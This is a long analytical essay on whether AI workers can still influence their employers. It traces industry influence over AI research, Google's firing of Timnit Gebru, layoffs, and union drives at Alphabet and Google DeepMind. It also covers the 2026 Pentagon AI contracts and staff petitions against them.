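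A blog post that borrows the essay's title, *The steep cost of capture* (2025), challenges the second step. Newer companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also gathered the money, computers and talent to build leading models, so large incumbents have no monopoly. The post concedes that researchers still need the industry's goodwill. In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) found that publishing AI models for anyone to use allows some outside scrutiny but does not by itself disperse power in the industry.

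The third step has the most support. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of Whittaker's examples, including company-sponsored doctoral programs, company offices on campuses, and a partnership between Amazon and the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness." The 2025 paper *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* reaches a similar view of the wider field, pointing out that tech companies generate and control the data scientists need to study their products and fund much of the research.

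In a passage that the sociologist Antonio Casilli shared on a mailing list, Whittaker writes that companies neutralize criticism partly by "funding and elevating their weakest critics." She adds that they promote technical remedies, such as "bias bounties" for finding flaws, which treat discrimination as a problem of faulty code and leave out scholars without computer science training. But a company may fund researchers who already agree with it, which makes it harder to show that its money changes what they conclude. To show this, someone would have to compare their work before and after the funding, or with that of similar researchers who had none.

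Whittaker compares tech companies' influence over AI research with the Cold War, when the US military funded much of American science. She writes that the military's influence served "to punish whistleblowers, chill dissent, and incentivize complacency." One news report she cites is about a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defense program, whom the Army accused of falsifying his credentials. The comparison shows that a funder can distort a field without dictating every result. Tech companies are in one way better placed to do this than the military was, because they also employ many of the researchers who study their products.

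Organized workers have a modest role in the essay. According to the blog post's summary, Whittaker wants academics and tech workers to talk openly about the bias that industry money introduces and to organize to protect each other from the backlash. This would help critics keep speaking but would not give them a part in deciding what companies build, whereas the board seat that the walkout demanded would have.

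The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker cofounded, has since sought support well beyond tech staff. In a roadmap for action, it urges researchers and advocates to connect AI with movements for economic populism and issues rooted in people's daily lives.

### Timnit Gebru and the "positive tone"

The best-known test of Whittaker's argument took place inside Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper in 2020 with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. She told the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure in an interview that the outline began with the environmental harm of training such models, which often falls on people who don't benefit from them.

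In late November, Google executive Megan Kacholia called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting and gave her "a jarring command" (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). Gebru says Google fired her for refusing to withdraw the paper, and two engineers quit over her treatment, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Google said she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research.

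That December, internal documents showed that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. This directly supports the claim that companies shape what the public learns about AI. But the instruction applied to Google's own employees, and most employers have some control over what their staff publish. Neither episode shows that Google could exert similar control over a university researcher.

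Google also failed to suppress the paper, which appeared in 2021 and became one of the most famous criticisms of large language models. But its author no longer worked at the company. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that an institution that employs ethicists controls how they can use their expertise to criticize it. Gebru similarly said that even while she worked at Google, it was easier to influence the company through outside pressure.

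Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur. The institute shows that critical research can continue without the industry's money, as does the study of tech worker campaigns by Boag and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both are evidence against any strong version of Whittaker's claim. But while researchers don't need a company's permission to criticize published systems or count protests in newspapers, they do need it to study the company's private data, so the dependence she describes remains for that kind of research.

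### Layoffs and fear

Laura Nolan gave layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry as a second reason for the loss of leverage. In 2018 management had to worry that angry engineers would leave for other jobs. That threat is weaker when jobs are scarce, even if the company does not punish protesters.

Bargaining power may also have weakened more for some employees than for others. *Google layoffs hit 52 jobs in Washington state* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google cut those jobs in August 2026, the same week it lost four star AI researchers. A few people with rare skills may still have plenty of bargaining power while most of their colleagues have little.

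Sum and colleagues give the best account of how fear affects organizing. They interviewed 44 US organizers from 28 workplaces for about 90 minutes each. One said that two rounds of layoffs had a "chilling effect" because people worried that speaking up would put them on the next list. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay in the country to their employer, feared deportation. Some engineers had been out of work for more than a year.

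Some of the organizers interviewed believed that their employers had used layoffs to retaliate against them, but this is hard to prove because US companies can usually fire people without giving a reason. After a round of layoffs, one company offered each employee a payment to leave. Most of them took it, including the remaining organizers, and the union dissolved.

However, reprisals did not always suppress dissent. Two organizers said that the firing of outspoken colleagues had prompted their union drives, and threats of layoffs mobilized many other workers. Sum and colleagues spoke only to people who had organized, so they can't say how many others stayed silent out of fear. They recruited partly through activist networks, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns.

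Timing helps a little to show whether reprisals or layoffs weakened dissent. Reported protests began to fall before the large tech layoffs of 2022 and 2023, so layoffs can't explain the start of the decline. Google's firings in late 2019 fit the timing better. But activism also fell at other companies, which Google's conduct alone can't explain, and the pandemic began within months of the firings and may also have contributed. Most likely, reprisals first made protesting riskier, and layoffs later made the consequences of losing a job worse.

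### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google's response did not entirely stop employees from unionizing. In January 2021, after a year of organizing in secret, employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. It soon had more than 800 members, including contractors and temporary staff. Its executive chair, Parul Koul, said the union wanted a say over "the kinds of contracts Google accepts," as well as over pay and discrimination. She also named the treatment of AI ethics researchers as one of its grievances.

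The union is a minority union, which represents only workers who join and can't negotiate a collective contract. Its first 800 members were less than 0.5% of Google's employees and contractors. It can still help individuals. When a data center contractor was suspended for discussing pay with coworkers, the union filed a labor board charge and she was back at work within a week. That dispute concerned pay, where workers' legal protections are strongest, and Google could settle it without changing any AI product or contract.

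In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Sundar Pichai and three other executives, and more than 100 employees rallied outside Google's headquarters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). About as many employees signed the petition against Maven, so losing internal mailing lists has not made mass organizing impossible. But the employees in 2026 asked for protection from layoffs, not for a say in what Google does with AI.

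## Whether AI workers still have leverage in 2026

In 2020, when the protests at Google were still recent, Belfield asked why AI workers had been able to influence their employers and whether that influence would last. Belfield starts from the economist Albert Hirschman's two responses to an objectionable organization: trying to change it from within (voice) and leaving it (exit). How much workers can achieve through either depends on their bargaining power, which is their ability to harm the other side if it doesn't agree and to withstand the harm that failing to agree does to them.

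### Five conditions for bargaining power

From earlier research on unions and employers, Belfield took five conditions that affect bargaining power and judged how well AI workers met each one.

| Condition | Why it matters | Belfield's judgment in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Management can't sit out a dispute if the product needs constant upkeep or consumers may turn against it | Favorable |
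| The structure of bargaining | Workers gain power from unions and lose it through confidentiality agreements | Unfavorable |
| Reliance on skilled staff | A company can't run on a skeleton crew if replacements are hard to find | Favorable |
| The labor market | Workers who can easily find another job can afford to object | Favorable, future unclear |
| Commitment to collective action | A threat to protest or quit needs people willing to carry it out | Fairly favorable, future unclear |

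AI specialists with little or no industry experience could then earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which suggested employers couldn't find enough of them. In a small UK survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. Even Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power."

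Belfield warned that AI workers' leverage might not last. Governments were paying for more doctorates, and online courses were training more programmers. If the supply of AI workers grew faster than demand, employers would depend less on each of them. A larger workforce might also agree on less, because its members would not have spent years attending the same small conferences.

Belfield also described employees as a "veto player," a political science term for anyone who can block a change by refusing to agree to it. The US government and some managers wanted companies to work on military AI, including autonomous weapons, and apparently thought no one else needed to agree. Many employees disagreed, so the change stalled.

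The comparison is imperfect because Google's staff never had a right to block anything, and their veto worked only while management thought the consequences of overriding them would be too serious. A veto can also only block changes, so it no longer helps protesters once a company has signed a military contract and they need management to change course.

### From the weapons pledge to "any lawful purpose"

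On February 4, 2025, Google removed the pledges against weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, although DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Hassabis, Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind also ruled out military or intelligence uses of its technology. Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles." That is hard to reconcile with the revised text, which no longer contained the two prohibitions.

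In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and defense contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

In late April, Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on classified networks. The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. US authorities can lawfully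 buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which legal experts regard as mass surveillance in practice.

Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and by early May about 1,000 had signed. Google did not yield and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

The Maven petition had more than four times as many signatures as the 2026 letter by the time Google gave way, but its organizers had about two months to collect them. The letter reached 1,000 about a week after the Pentagon deal, which Google never announced internally, so some employees didn't know there was anything to sign. Still, far more employees signed the July petition on layoffs, whose demands included voluntary exit offers, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). The totals can't show whether fewer employees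 objected to the deal or fewer were willing to sign an objection.

### The appeal to Jeff Dean

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried a different approach. Turner thought Google would hardly care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but could not ignore a few people who were hard to replace. The Group of Nine had used similar leverage in 2018, though they were easier to replace. Turner's main hope was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project, who had personally signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons.

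In late February Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to act and collected more than 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division. Dean then signed an amicus brief (a court submission from people who are not parties to the case) supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had dropped Maven and partly because of the brief. The 2018 protest therefore still worried some officials eight years later, but it did not prevent a deal.

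Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed the draft to senior policy staff. Less senior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never answered Turner. Turner learned from a group chat late one night that Google had signed the deal, and left the company on June 9.

Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal and guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding restriction. This inference is weak because Google had just seen what happened to Anthropic and might have let even its chief scientist go. Dean left in August 2026, but no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon. It is still unknown whether one indispensable person could have changed Google's decision.

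Google does turn down some military work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review. But management runs that review, and staff have no right to take part in it.

### What had changed since 2018

Several of Belfield's conditions had worsened by 2026. Workers now had to worry about automation as well as layoffs. Former Google engineer Laura Nolan told Fortune that companies think AI "may even be able to replace engineers," and a DeepMind researcher said automation was already making internal protest harder. Belfield had expected new competition for jobs to come from graduates rather than from the systems AI workers were building.

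Leaving also became a weaker threat because, although Google still loses the researcher, it can delay their move to a competitor. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) describes contracts that bar former DeepMind employees from joining rivals for up to 12 months while Google pays them.

Belfield thought consumer companies such as Google were vulnerable because the public could turn against them. That still holds for Google's search engine and chatbot. But the public can't see what happens on a classified network, and users who want to punish Google have few alternatives to switch to. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) counted seven AI companies with "lawful use" agreements, and according to Nolan they include OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

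The biggest change is in the consequences Google would have faced for giving in to its workers. In 2018 Google gave up future revenue by dropping Maven, but it could let rivals that already wanted Pentagon work take it, and the government did not punish Google. In 2026 Google could point to Anthropic and argue that refusing would bring serious legal and business risks.

Belfield's five conditions concern the pressure workers can put on an employer, and don't cover what a government might do to an employer that sides with its workers. Google's staff could therefore have been as strong as in 2018 and still have lost. Current and former employees told Fortune that their leverage had eroded, and they are probably right, but the Pentagon deal alone doesn't prove it.

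### OpenAI and Microsoft

Two other companies made some concessions. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement soon after publicly backing Anthropic's limits. Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

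In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, but kept its other business with the Israeli military. Employees and former employees had campaigned against its Israeli contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The new pressure that summer came from outside the company, when the Guardian and its partners reported in August that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review in response.

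Neither case isolates the effect of staff pressure. At OpenAI, staff, customers and the press all objected within a short time. At Microsoft, the press report seems to have been decisive, since the company had resisted the same employees for months before it. Their protests may have contributed indirectly, by drawing reporters' attention to the contracts or making the report harder to ignore.

Google faced less outside pressure. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that management seemed to hope people had moved on after the outcry over OpenAI. If so, Google benefited from signing later. The comparison fits Belfield's point about consumers better than the idea that employees alone can block military work. It is also unclear how much either concession achieved, because Altman's was a promise to renegotiate and Microsoft's covered one customer's use of certain services.

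### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Workers' most serious attempt to gain a permanent say began at DeepMind's London headquarters. Staff started organizing in February 2025, after Google dropped the weapons pledge. In May 2026 they asked for recognition of two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, to represent them jointly. Recognition means that an employer accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that a union bargains for a group of its staff.

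Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, explains that only CWU members at DeepMind took part in the vote, and that 98 percent of them backed the bid to unionize. The figure doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree, though Semafor and other outlets reported that DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionize.

The workers want Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI and to restore the weapons pledge. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan they hoped for a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, "or even on the Alphabet board." The walkout's organizers had asked for a board seat in 2018.

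On May 19, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). By November, however, a CWU official was saying that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the talks to human resources.

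On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a tribunal that can compel an employer to recognize a union. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a WIRED report, puts the proposed group at roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a figure of 1,200 for the London office. If Google and the unions don't agree on who the group includes, the CAC decides.

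A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset." As of December 1, staff were still waiting to vote.

The law has recently become more favorable to the unions. To win a recognition ballot, they now need only a majority of the votes cast. Until April 2026 they also needed at least 40 percent of the whole group to vote in favor, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The committee can accept an application only if at least 10 percent of the group belong to the unions, and it can order recognition without a ballot if more than half do. But if the unions lose a ballot, they can't apply again for the same group for three years.

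Unions also gained a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google would let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British sites. Belfield had suggested that new union laws could improve the structure of bargaining, the one condition that was plainly unfavorable in 2020, and this has started to happen in Britain.

DeepMind's employment contracts weaken workers' leverage. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes staff frustration with legal limits on what they can say. One clause bars researchers from disparaging the company for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, made the contract public after resigning in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that she had stopped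 working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. Her resignation didn't change the deal, but Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the lifelong clause, including in existing contracts.

Steinhorn also makes the best case that these workers still have leverage. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, worries about losing researchers and would struggle to train replacements because the technology changes so fast. Liguori argues that AI companies could not withstand a strike, since their models need continuous maintenance. Most of these claims come from people who want the union to succeed, and nobody has tested them. The CWU has said its campaign includes "research strikes," in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini, but Liguori told Steinhorn a strike was not close.

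### What legal recognition would cover

Winning the ballot would not give DeepMind's staff the right to refuse military work. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC)'s official guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, states that recognition imposed by law covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The employer must also consult the union about training if the CAC has to set the bargaining procedure. The union could bargain over other subjects, such as ethical objections to a project, only if Google agreed.

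DeepMind already argues, according to Steinhorn, that employees can legally negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The guidance supports the company on the scope of compulsory bargaining. Even the unions, in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, ask staff to support bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays" and list no other subjects.

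The law therefore cannot compel everything the campaigners want. In an email to colleagues on the day of the application, they wrote that "we want a say in how AI is developed and deployed." Recognition would oblige Google to meet their representatives regularly. If the CAC set the bargaining procedure, that procedure would normally be legally enforceable, so Google could not drop it as easily as it dropped the weapons pledge. The unions could then raise the right to refuse and perhaps trade concessions on pay for it. But Google may lawfully decline to discuss that right, so the outcome would again depend on how much trouble the staff could cause.

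### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building new ones. The earlier Maven and Pentagon letters had addressed Google's management instead.

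A company that slows down or refuses a contract on its own may lose business to its rivals, and Anthropic's experience suggests it may lose much more. A company's management can't remove that risk even if it fully agrees with a staff petition, but a rule for all companies could. Turner reached a similar conclusion after leaving DeepMind, calling for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation because individuals "just don't do it reliably."

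Employees can't withhold their labor from a government as they can from Google. Their influence over government comes from what they know. Belfield describes AI workers as an "epistemic community," a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy goal. Such groups tend to be most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield expected AI workers to keep their access but thought their influence might shrink as the issue became more political.

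AI workers may also lack unity. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seem more concerned about AI's risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts. Many who would sign a letter about the pace of AI development may therefore not want to join a campaign like the one in London.
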